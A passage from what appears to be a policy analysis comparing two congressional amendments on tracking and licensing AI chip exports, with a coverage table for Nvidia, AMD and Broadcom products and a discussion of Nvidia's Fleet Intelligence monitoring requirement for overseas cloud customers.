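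The immediate cost to Nvidia looks small. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200s there, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. Whether the new law would require a licence for those sales depends on which chips they were and how the final text defines a covered chip.

### Different definitions for licensing and tracking

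The June amendments define chips differently. Huizenga's tracking amendment uses export control numbers, while Mast's licensing amendment also keeps the numerical tests from the original AI OVERWATCH Act. Both exclude central processors and products not meant for data centres, but only Huizenga's excludes network switch chips.

The table applies the June drafts to products sold for data centres unless it says otherwise. It does not show the December bill's coverage.

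| Product | Tracking amendment | Licensing amendment | Sale to China under the licensing amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Rubin | covered | covered | prohibited |
| H200, MI325X | covered | covered | possible with a licence |
| H20 | unclear, probably not covered | covered | possible with a licence |
| Loose high-bandwidth memory | covered | covered | possible with a licence |
| Fast network switch chips | excluded | possibly covered | possible with a licence |
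| Server central processors | excluded | excluded | this amendment adds no requirement |
| RTX 5090, sold as a gaming card | excluded | excluded | this amendment adds no requirement |

The most important difference concerns the H20, which only Mast's bandwidth test clearly covers. The licensing amendment would require a licence to resell an H20 from Malaysia to China, but the tracking amendment would probably not help reveal an illegal sale.

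Network switches have the opposite problem. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, a switch chip for data centres, can move 51.2 terabits (6,400 gigabytes) per second, almost six times the limit of 1,100 gigabytes per second that Mast's amendment sets for interconnect bandwidth. The limit applies to chips with a "digital processing unit", which the amendment does not define, so Broadcom could argue that a switch has none. Without a clear exclusion, Broadcom might have to apply for a licence for a product that the tracking amendment deliberately leaves out.

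The definitions could also diverge over time. Mast's amendment has its own thresholds, so if BIS raised the limits in 3A090, a chip could leave the tracking list but still need a licence for China.

A maker would therefore have to check each product against two lists. That would be manageable for Nvidia or AMD, which already have staff for export classification, but harder for a start-up that sells only a few thousand chips. The duties differ even for a product on both lists. For example, an H200 going to Germany would need location verification but no licence under Mast's amendment.

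The two amendments also treat cloud companies differently. Mast's amendment has a licence exemption for "trusted" US companies, which would have to keep at least half of their covered computing power in the United States. The tracking amendment has no matching exemption, so Amazon could qualify as trusted and still have to secure its chips before sending them to its own data centre in Malaysia. Amazon might be able to use the same annual audit for both amendments, but only if Commerce accepted one set of evidence.

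The tracking requirement applies worldwide, so a narrower list makes sense for it, but leaving out the H20 defeats the purpose of both measures. Congress could fix this by extending the tracking requirement to any chip that needs a licence for China under the other provision, and by using the same exclusion for network switches in both.

### Nvidia's requirement for its own customers

On November 30, Nvidia announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States must adopt Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

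The announcement weakens the argument that tracking is impractical, at least for Nvidia's recent data-centre chips. It is weaker evidence of how well tracking would work against a determined smuggler, who might disable the software.

Nvidia's policy binds its customers because they want Nvidia's chips. A Malaysian neocloud that buys B300s has to accept the software, but Nvidia has no power over the same company's AMD MI355X accelerators. The announced policy also does not cover a Malaysian bank that runs B300s for itself, because the bank is not a neocloud. If the neocloud later sells its servers, the new owner may have no contract with Nvidia.

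A statutory definition applies to products rather than customers. The June list covers both the B300 and the MI355X, whoever makes or buys them, and the requirement would apply again when the neocloud sold its servers to a new end user. The amendment treats a violation as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, which carries civil and criminal penalties. Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer that breaks its rules, but it can't fine one, and it can change or withdraw the policy at any time.

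Nvidia's policy could cover more chips than the law and take effect sooner. The company can require Fleet Intelligence on chips outside 3A090, such as the H20, if the software supports them. Huizenga's amendment gives Commerce 270 days from enactment to propose regulations and a year from enactment to finish them. If those deadlines survived and the bill became law in December 2026, the final rule might not appear until December 2027.

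Adopting Fleet Intelligence would not automatically satisfy the law either. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The software might provide both, but Commerce would decide whether its results were reliable enough. Commerce would also have to explain how its rules work in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, which could be a problem for software that reports to an American company. If Commerce accepted the software, Nvidia would have a head start over chipmakers without similar software.
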